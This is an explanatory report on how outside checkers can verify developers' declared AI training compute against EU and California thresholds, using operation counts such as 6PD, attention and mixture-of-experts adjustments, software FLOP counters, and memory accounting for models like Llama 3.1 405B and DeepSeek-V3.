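# Checking reported AI training compute from model architecture: analytical counts and learned cost predictors

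## Compute thresholds and how developers report training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Laws in the European Union and two American states set thresholds for this total. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold has extra obligations to the authorities or the public, such as providing risk assessments and reporting serious incidents. The reasoning is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that a developer can calculate the total early, before anyone has tested what the model can do.

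Developers calculate and report their own training compute. This keeps the rules inexpensive to administer, but the authority that receives a figure has no independent measurement to compare it with. One possible remedy is to check the figure against the model's design. An engineer who knows the design can count the operations that training requires, or use a statistical model fitted to measured training runs to predict the resources a new run should need. How useful either method is to a sceptical outsider depends on what happens during training and what the law requires developers to disclose.

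### What happens during training

Nearly all of these models are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Even a small language model has around a billion of them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and predicts the next token. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training means adjusting the parameters repeatedly until the predictions become good.

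Each training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser step. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the network, multiplying and adding at every layer, and compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually followed. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The optimiser step then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of the arithmetic is in the two passes, because their arithmetic grows with the number of tokens, while the optimiser step runs only once per batch, and a batch may hold millions of tokens.

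The total therefore depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI law, give two examples. Both use a rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly twice as much even though the model is less than a sixth of the size.

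FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a chip's speed, not the total number of operations in a training run. In another example, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and that training achieves half of that. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. On those assumptions, one chip would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks.

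### The thresholds

The EU has two relevant compute thresholds under its AI Act, and they differ in legal weight. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is set in the Act itself, in *Article 51* of the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes online. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

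A provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model, although over the threshold, falls short of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission treats the duties as binding as soon as the model meets the threshold, even while a challenge is pending.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not Article 51. The guidelines use it as an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based the number on the compute developers typically use to train models of about a billion parameters. It changed its first proposal after deciding that some models in its original sample, built by academic groups and non-profits only for research, were unrepresentative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even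 at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold may still qualify if it can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models have a lighter set of duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

There is also a relative threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The modifying company's legal status therefore depends on the original developer's compute figure.

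These figures are all meant to be provisional. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes the systemic-risk threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 lets the Commission change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The threshold had not changed as of 27 July 2026. The consolidated text of that date marks every change made by the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, and shows none in Article 51. The lower figure also appears unchanged, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July, gives 10^23 as the current indicator. That update dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025.

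The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute, is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when deploying the model. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. The figure dates back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to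 report to the federal government on training runs above the threshold.

### Who reports what, and to whom

In the EU, developers mainly report training compute by notifying the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify it within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers have to reserve chips long before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts and to notify at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their usage and notify later if the total exceeds it. A declared figure may therefore be a forecast, and anyone checking it first needs to know whether it describes a planned run or a finished model.

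The notification must include the provider's estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The European Commission allows any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and it describes two common ones. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. An architecture-based count multiplies the number of operations the model's design requires for one forward and backward pass by the number of passes made in training.

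Both methods need information from inside the company, which knows how many chips it ran, for how long, and how much text it used. For two of its eight sample models, the Commission took the chip-hours from model cards, the descriptive documents that developers publish alongside their models, and assumed a utilisation of 50%. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that these official estimates of training compute also began with what developers chose to publish.

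The technical documentation is the second place where a compute figure appears. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep this file up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which, in the Commission's summary, include the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. This is useful to a checker because the declared total and the design behind it are in the same file. Article 53 also allows the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods for this part of the file, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation".

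Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk. Anyone can therefore study the architecture of an open model below 10^25 FLOP, but its developer need not document total training compute. The developer of a closed model below that threshold must document both the architecture and the compute total, but outsiders have no right to see either.

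The European Commission can demand more information from providers than the public can. Under *Article 91*, it may request documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance, and a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If those answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

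When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it receives another statement from the provider, with a penalty if the statement turns out to be wrong. The penalty encourages honesty only to the extent that somebody could discover the error. Article 52 also depends on discovery, because the Commission can designate a systemic-risk model that the provider failed to notify only once it "becomes aware" of the model. If a developer wrongly puts its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it sends no notification, and the Commission receives nothing that would prompt it to check the figure.

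California's law relies on the developer even more heavily. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and, for the larger developers, summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require a compute figure. The developer decides whether it has passed 10^26, and the public can tell what it decided only by whether a report appears. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But to show that a developer had wrongly treated itself as exempt, the Attorney General would first have to establish how much compute training the model took.

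### The question for an outside checker

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers how to estimate training compute and the harder problem of verifying it for both declared and undeclared runs. An undeclared run has to be detected, because there is no reported figure to test. For a declared run, the checker has the developer's figure and, if the documentation is complete, a description of the model.

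From the architecture, an engineer can write out the model's computation graph, which lists every operation the model performs and the sizes of its input and output arrays. The graph is a good basis for calculating how much arithmetic one pass through the model takes. Total training compute also depends on how many passes the developer ran in its data centres over several weeks or months, and the developer may be the only one who knows that number. A test that depends on such private information is not an independent check, even if the arithmetic is counted carefully.

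Suppose a developer reports total training compute of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the European threshold, and says the model needs no notification. The developer also provides a full and accurate description of the architecture. Can someone who knows the architecture, but has no particular reason to trust the developer, tell whether the compute figure is true?

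## Counting operations from the architecture

A checker with a description of the model can start by calculating how much arithmetic the model requires for each token of text. Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so the rule for counting operations in a matrix multiplication gives most of the total.

### From one matrix multiplication to 6PD

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns produces a matrix with m × n entries. Each entry is the sum of k products, which takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2mkn FLOP. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) bases its count of a language model's training operations on this rule.

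In a neural network, one of the two matrices usually holds parameters and the other holds the data passing through. If a layer has a k × n matrix of parameters, a single token enters as a row of k numbers, so m is 1 and the multiplication takes 2kn FLOP. The matrix has kn parameters, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition.

The backward pass costs twice as much, because it needs two multiplications for every one in the forward pass, each of the same size. One calculates how the error would change with each parameter, which the optimiser needs for its update. The other calculates how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own part of the backward pass. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and 6 for both passes together. For a model with P parameters trained on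 D tokens, training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6PD

The Commission's examples use this rule of thumb. The guidelines cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which arrives at the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The derivation also shows that 6 is too high when developers freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen layer doesn't need the calculation for updating its own parameters, so it requires only 4 FLOP per parameter per token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. If all the earlier layers are frozen too, the backward pass can stop before it reaches any of them, and the frozen layer requires only 2.

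A model that only scores or generates text also uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues use this to count a late training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In that stage, a frozen reference model (2 FLOP) ran alongside the model in training (6 FLOP). At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 150 million tokens took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

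The rule counts only matrix multiplication. Networks also rescale and exponentiate individual numbers, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, lists these scalar operations separately in its count for Llama 3. The number of operations per number is an adjustable input in its formulas. If it is set to five, scalar operations make up less than 0.1% of the compute in the 405-billion-parameter model's forward pass, so a checker can ignore them.

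Which parameters go into P matters more. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The model converts each input token to numbers by looking up its row, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies its final result by a table of the same size to score every possible next token, which is a full matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of their parameter count, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference in detail.

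The two conventions differ by about 1% for the largest models, but for small models the choice can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. The Commission's 600-million-parameter example comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If its vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers, and the model uses one table both to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, that table holds 154 million parameters. Excluding them lowers the result to 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the Commission's indicator of 10^23 for general-purpose models. The higher figure is the better count of the arithmetic because the computer does perform the scoring step.

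### The attention term

The number of operations needed to process a token also depends on how much text surrounds it. Most of today's large language models are transformers, which are built around attention, a step in which each token draws on information from other tokens in its context. For every token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the other tokens' keys to determine how relevant each of them is, then adds up their values, weighted by that relevance.

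The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are parameters, so 6PD covers them. The two multiplications that follow combine data with data and involve no parameters, so 6PD leaves them out. The number of operations they require grows with the length of the context.

Narayanan and colleagues count the operations in a whole transformer layer. In the table below, h is the model's width (how many numbers represent a token between layers) and s is the context length in tokens.

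| Step in one layer | Forward-pass FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Producing queries, keys and values | 6h² |
| Comparing queries with keys | 2sh |
| Summing the values | 2sh |
| Projecting the result back to the model's width | 2h² |
| Feed-forward network, which processes each token separately | 16h² |
| Total | 24h² + 4sh |

A layer of this kind has 12h² parameters, so the term 24h² is the usual 2 FLOP per parameter. Attention adds the other term, 4sh, which is s/(6h) times the first. Both terms are twice as large in the backward pass, so this ratio is the same for training as a whole.

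Kaplan and colleagues use an attention term half that size, which adds s/(12h). Masking would account for the factor of two. A model must not have access to the tokens it is being trained to predict, so each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which on average make up half the context. A simple program computes all the comparisons and discards the forbidden half, while a more efficient one skips most of that half. The Commission's guidelines do not settle which version a provider should count, so a checker has to find out which one the provider used.

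### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published almost everything needed to count the operations for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly in contexts of 8,192 tokens. The model is dense, meaning every token uses all the parameters. The paper reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns to predict text.

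The layer dimensions are enough to check the parameter count. In each layer, the query and output matrices have 16,384 × 16,384 entries each, and the key and value matrices are each one-sixteenth that size. The feed-forward network has three matrices of 16,384 × 53,248. That makes 3.19 billion parameters per layer, or 401.6 billion in 126 layers. Two vocabulary tables with 128,000 rows each bring the total to 405.8 billion. Because Meta released the weights, anyone can confirm these dimensions.

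The formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches Meta's figure to two significant digits, so Meta probably used the same formula.

A careful count also includes attention. The model's width is twice its usual context length, so attention adds about 8% to the operations for its 405 billion parameters if the count includes masked positions, and about 4% if it leaves them out. Contexts of 131,072 tokens are 16 times as long, so attention adds 134% with masked positions and 67% without.

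Meta therefore saved long contexts for the end of pre-training, lengthening them in six stages from 8,192 tokens to about 131,000 over roughly 800 billion training tokens. Erben and colleagues treat this as 5% of training at the full context length of 131,072 tokens. Their detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and they consider the gap of about 6% from 6PD small enough to recommend 6PD in most cases. The table shows how the total varies with the treatment of attention.

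| Treatment of attention in Llama 3.1 405B | Total FLOP | Increase over 6PD |
|---|---|---|
| None (6PD) | 3.79 × 10^25 | – |
| 8,192-token contexts throughout, without masked positions | 3.95 × 10^25 | 4% |
| 8,192-token contexts throughout, with masked positions | 4.11 × 10^25 | 8% |
| 5% of tokens in 131,072-token contexts, without masked positions | 4.07 × 10^25 | 7% |
| 5% of tokens in 131,072-token contexts, with masked positions | 4.34 × 10^25 | 15% |

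Including long contexts and leaving out masked positions gives a total that almost matches the one in the Joint Research Centre study, so the study probably used the same method. A developer who counted the masked positions would get twice the increase for the same training run.

This count still simplifies what Meta did. Meta's training sequences could contain several documents, and its mask also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. If an 8,192-token sequence held eight documents of equal length, the attention computation the design requires would fall to an eighth and add only 0.5%. Calculating the actual saving would require the document lengths.

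D is also uncertain. Meta's report describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens in 8,192-token contexts, "followed by" the long-context stage, so it is unclear whether the 15.6 trillion includes the 800 billion long-context tokens. If it does not, 6PD rises by 5% to 4.0 × 10^25, about as large a change as the choice of attention formula makes.

### The Commission's definition of a large model

The European Commission offers the 6PD formula for "some dense large language models". Footnote 13 of its guidelines defines "large" as having far more parameters than one-twelfth of the context length in tokens. The Commission says this condition is meant to ensure that attention contributes negligibly to the operation count.

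Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines cite for the formula, compare one-twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. The twelfth comes from their attention term, s/(12h), which reaches 100% when the width is one-twelfth of the context length. The parameter count has no such relationship to the compute that attention requires, so the footnote looks like a drafting error.

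If the test uses the parameter count instead of the width, practically any language model passes. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, the threshold is one-twelfth of that, or about 10,900. The Commission's 600-million-parameter example exceeds it by a factor of more than 50,000. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it by a factor of 37 million, even though attention adds at least two-thirds to its compute at that length if each context holds a single document.

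Attention compute is negligible only when a model's width is much more than one-twelfth of its context length. If the width is only slightly more, the model uses almost as much compute on attention as on its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because most of their models were much wider than this threshold. Under the count that leaves out masked positions, the width must be at least 1.7 times the context length to keep attention below 5%. Llama 3.1 405B meets this condition at a context length of 8,192 tokens but not at 131,072.

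This error could change a model's classification. Suppose a developer trained a model with the shape of Llama 3 70B (80 layers and a width of 8,192) entirely on single documents of 131,072 tokens, and that 6PD came to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would easily pass the test in footnote 13, so the developer could report the 6PD figure and stay below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Including attention would raise the total to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training mainly on such long contexts would depart from current practice, and Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if developers start doing so.

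### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of P

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Most of their layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) states that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

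Whether 6PD puts the model above the systemic-risk threshold depends on which parameters P counts. Using the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

Active parameters are the right choice, because an expert the router skips performs no multiplications for that token. Erben and colleagues recommend the same. The Commission's guidelines define P as "the total number of model parameters", which causes no error for the dense models the definition is intended for. Applying it to a mixture-of-experts model would overstate training compute, in this case by a factor of 18.

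*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the dimensions of the model's parts layer by layer, and a checker can use them to rebuild the figure of 37 billion. The model has 61 layers, of which 58 contain 257 experts each, and every expert has 44 million parameters. Nine experts process each token, eight selected by the routing step and one shared by all tokens. Adding the attention matrices, the three dense layers, the routing parameters and the output table gives 36.6 billion active parameters. Including the input table would bring the total to 37.6 billion, but using it takes only a lookup.

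Attention makes up a larger share of the compute in a model like this, because using fewer experts reduces the parameter term but not the attention term. DeepSeek-V3 trained on contexts of about 4,000 tokens, half the length of Llama's, but its attention is unusually wide. Its 128 attention heads, which carry out the comparisons in parallel, have a combined width more than twice the model's. The standard formulas assume that the two widths are equal, so they underestimate the compute here. A direct count of the heads shows that attention adds about 14% if masked positions are excluded and 28% if they are included.

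The training method adds more arithmetic because, at each position, DeepSeek-V3 also learns to predict the token after the next one. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this requires an extra transformer block and another use of the output table, and that it adds training time, which DeepSeek did not examine in its own experiments. Based on the model's dimensions, the extra work is equivalent to about 1.6 billion more active parameters, or 4%. Counting only the part of the network that predicts the next token would omit this work.

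The pre-training count is between 3.9 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP when attention and the extra prediction are included. The upper figure is 31% above plain 6PD, a much larger gap than Erben and colleagues found for Llama. Their support for the simple formula is based on a dense model and does not apply to this one. Both refined figures are still less than half of the threshold. DeepSeek also published the chip-hours for the run, which can be used to check both figures separately.

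### Counting with software

Counting operations by hand is slow, and both people and language models make mistakes when they do it. Software can automate much of the work. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes a counter called FlopCounterMode. The user switches it on and runs the model on a sample batch. Each time the model calls one of PyTorch's basic operations, the counter puts the sizes of the arrays into a formula for that operation, such as 2mkn for a matrix multiplication. It then adds up the results for each part of the model.

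The backward pass uses the same basic operations, so the counter can measure it directly without assuming that it takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Because the formulas depend only on the sizes of the arrays, PyTorch can run the model with empty placeholders instead of real numbers. A checker can therefore count the operations in a very large model on an ordinary computer.

DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, has a similar profiler. It monitors the functions that programmers use to assemble layers, counts the operations in the forward pass and estimates that the backward pass takes twice as many. Erben and colleagues suggest it for models whose parameter use is hard to work out by hand.

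These tools can only count operations they have a formula for. To make training faster, developers often write custom kernels, which are small programs that run directly on the chip and combine several steps. PyTorch's counter may register such a kernel as a single unfamiliar operation, which adds nothing to the total unless someone supplies a formula. If the attention step were in an unrecognised kernel, the total would drop to roughly 6PD. If DeepSeek-V3's expert layers were in one, the counter would miss more than 60% of the arithmetic that involves parameters. These omissions always make the total too low, which would suit a developer hoping to stay below a threshold.

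Some programs also run different operations depending on the data. A model might stop early on easy tokens, or limit how many tokens each expert processes and skip the rest. The counter records only the operations run for the sample batch, which may not be typical of the whole training run. Empty placeholders make this worse because they contain no data to determine which operations run. A rough count by hand can help catch such errors. For an ordinary transformer, it should be close to the software's total, and a large gap suggests that a formula is missing or that the sample batch was unusual.

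### What the design requires and what the chips perform

The counts so far cover the operations that the design requires, but the chips may perform more. The most important reason is activation recomputation. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. To save memory, a developer can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass by running the forward pass again.

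Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Developers accept the extra arithmetic because recomputation frees memory for larger batches. Narayanan and colleagues tested this on a model with 145 billion parameters. Recomputation made training up to 33% slower with small batches, but it also allowed large batches, with which training ran up to twice as fast as the best result without recomputation.

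Their time estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows how large the effect on a count can be. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At the speed they measured, 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 1,024 chips would need 34 days. That amounts to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while 6PD gives 3.15 × 10^23. So even if neither made a mistake, an inspector using accurate hardware records would get a figure a third higher than one using the architecture.

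*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations that the design requires, from hardware FLOPs, the operations that the chips perform. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not count recomputation, so in this respect the legal figure corresponds to model FLOPs. To exclude recomputation, a provider that bases its estimate on hardware records has to work out how much it used. Meta avoided the problem for most of Llama 3's pre-training because it was able to train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputation, a fact that cannot be inferred from the architecture alone.

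Compilers, the programs that translate a model's code into instructions for the chip, also change the number of operations. A compiler may remove a calculation whose result is never used, or enlarge a matrix to a size the chip handles efficiently. It may also change the order of a calculation. The product of three matrices is the same whichever pair the computer multiplies first, but one order can take many times more arithmetic than the other. Erben and colleagues mention compilation, driver settings and the chip's instruction set as reasons that any figure for training compute is approximate, and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

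Finally, new kinds of arithmetic make it less clear what counts as an operation. Developers increasingly use numbers with fewer digits of precision, which chips process faster. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its floating-point precision, so lower precision doesn't change an architecture-based count. Erben and colleagues, however, suggest that the count for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit parameters, could fall from 6PD to as little as 0.16PD.

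That estimate is doubtful because it is based on energy use. It was calculated by dividing 6 by about 38, since the source data show BitNet's operations using about 38 times less energy than ordinary ones. But using less energy for an addition doesn't reduce the number of operations. Even if the design eliminated every multiplication and kept every addition, the count would fall only by half. The type of number could matter more under the wording of the laws. California's threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's refers only to floating-point operations. A training run that used largely integer arithmetic could therefore count in full in California but only in part in the EU.

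## Counting memory from the architecture

A checker can also use a description of the model to calculate much of the memory that training needs. Memory is a stricter limit than speed, because a developer can run slow chips for longer, but a program that needs 90 GB on a chip with 80 GB will crash. A declared run must therefore at least have fitted in the memory of the declared hardware.

### What fills a chip's memory

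The parameters take up only a small part of the memory used in training. Training also stores a gradient for each parameter, which the backward pass computes. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, stores two more values for each parameter, a running average of its recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each adjustment.

The number of bytes depends on numerical precision. In mixed-precision training, chips do most of the multiplications with 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each. The optimiser updates a second copy of the parameters, stored in 32 bits, because many adjustments are too small to change a 16-bit value. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the standard accounting, which comes to 16 bytes per parameter. The table applies this accounting to Llama 3.1 405B.

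| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Second copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 3.24 TB |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

The total rises to 18 bytes if developers store gradients in 32 bits, and falls to 8 if they use an optimiser without running averages.

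In a mixture-of-experts model, every parameter takes up memory, including those in experts that a given token skips, because the next token may use them. By the same count, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need 10.7 TB, far more than Llama's, even though DeepSeek-V3 used only about a tenth as much training compute as Llama.

Activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, grow with the amount of text in progress. For a standard transformer in 16-bit precision, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives a formula that, without the attention scores, comes to

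activation memory ≈ 34 × b × s × h × L bytes

Here b is the number of sequences in progress at once, s the context length in tokens, h the model's width and L the number of layers. Llama's layers differ slightly from the standard ones, and counting their arrays gives a coefficient of about 32 instead of 34. With 34, a single 8,192-token sequence takes 575 GB in Llama 3.1 405B, more than seven H100s can hold.

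Storing the attention scores, one for every pair of tokens in each attention head, would add 5 × a × b × s² × L bytes, where a is the number of heads. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 128 heads, this would be another 5.4 TB per sequence. Modern attention kernels avoid storing the scores by recalculating them in the backward pass. *SlimPack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for training on texts of very different lengths, puts the backward pass for attention at about 2.5 times the computation of the forward pass as a result, instead of twice. A developer can also recompute everything inside each layer, so that the chips save only each layer's input, which takes 34 GB per sequence.

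*Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) groups activations with temporary buffers and fragmented memory because all three vary with settings such as batch size. Temporary buffers hold data briefly, for example while chips combine their gradients. Fragmented memory is free, but in pieces too small to use. *ZeRO* (2019) attributes fragmentation to mixing short-lived and long-lived data, and reduces it by moving the long-lived data into blocks reserved in advance. Finally, the framework holds some memory in reserve. PyTorch keeps blocks for quick reuse after the program has finished with the data in them.

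### The smallest cluster that could hold the model

The parameters, gradients and optimiser state of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.48 TB, which fills 81 chips of 80 GB and leaves no room for activations. This count assumes that the developer divides this data among the chips without duplication, as in *ZeRO*. Ordinary data parallelism, in which each chip holds a complete copy and works on different text, is impossible for a model this large.

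The minimum drops if the developer moves some of the data off the chips. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version of Adam that keeps the 32-bit parameters in the host computer's memory and moves the gradients and optimiser state there too. Only the 16-bit parameters then have to stay on the chips, and those would fit on 11 chips. A checker who relies on the conventional minimum of 81 chips therefore has to rule out offloading first.

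Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train the model, about 200 times the minimum of 81, because training on so few would have been far too slow. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, 81 H100s would take about 30 years to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while 16,384 would take about 54 days.

An analyst therefore cannot calculate total training compute from memory requirements. Memory determines how many chips a developer needs to take one training step, and later steps reuse the same memory. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025), a tool for predicting memory use, traces only the first three steps because memory use stabilises by the second or third. If the developer that declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP had really trained on 20% more text, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold for systemic risk, but the memory requirement would be the same.

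### Declarations that could not have fitted

A memory count can show that a declared combination of model, batch and hardware is impossible. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips of 80 GB. It says it used mixed-precision Adam, processed eight 8,192-token sequences at a time, recomputed only the attention scores and offloaded nothing. The parameters, gradients and optimiser state would take 6.5 TB and the activations 4.6 TB, a total of 11.1 TB. The cluster has only 10.2 TB, so some part of the declaration must be false.

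The checker cannot tell from the count alone which part is wrong. The developer may have used more chips than it declared, which would cast doubt on a compute figure based on the declared number. Or it may have recomputed its activations, which would reduce the memory they need to less than 0.3 TB. The checker can test the second explanation against the hardware records, which should show the extra arithmetic, because full recomputation increases the arithmetic the chips perform by up to a third.

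This test needs more than the declared batch size, because developers often process a large batch a few sequences at a time and add up the gradients before the optimiser step. Activation memory therefore depends on how many sequences are in progress at once. If the developer divides the layers among groups of chips that pass their results from one group to the next, several portions of the batch are in progress at once, and Liu and colleagues note that their number directly determines peak memory. The developer has to supply all these settings, and one that wants to hide something can use the same formula to find and declare settings that fit.

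Close cases are harder to judge. With six sequences at a time instead of eight, the total is 9.9 TB, which leaves about 2.4 GB per chip for buffers, fragmentation and the framework's reserve. We cannot tell from the formula whether that is enough.

### Predicting memory from the computation graph

Engineers have built more exact estimators because running out of memory wastes expensive chip time. *Runtime Performance Prediction for Deep Learning Models with Graph Neural Network* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 4,960 failed training jobs at Microsoft, 8.8% of which had run out of chip memory.

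DNNMem, presented by Gao, Liu and colleagues in *Estimating GPU Memory Consumption of Deep Learning Models*, estimates memory use from a model's computation graph, without running the model. It applies formulas for the memory each operation needs and simulates how a framework allocates and frees memory. The DNNMem team tested it on five models in three frameworks and judged it effective. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026) discusses both DNNMem and Horus, a simpler analytical tool that mostly adds up array sizes.

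Later tests are less favourable to DNNMem. Shi and Elkhatib (2025), in *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis*, compared it with their own tool on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. DNNMem's median error was 16.8% with SGD, a simple optimiser that needs little memory, and 23.6% with Adam. Shi's group had an interest in the result. *xMem* also states that its version of DNNMem was reconstructed from the published description because the original code is not public, so the original might do better.

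Memory estimates from any static graph can be expected to contain errors, because the graph describes the forward and backward passes but not memory use in the optimiser step. Adam creates its running averages during the first optimiser step and keeps them for the rest of training, so a tool that uses only the graph has to add them by assumption.

The graph also omits parts of the surrounding program that affect memory. A training program has to clear the old gradients before calculating new ones, either at the start of a step or just before the backward pass. The model and its graph are the same either way, but if the program waits until just before the backward pass, the old gradients occupy memory throughout the forward pass.

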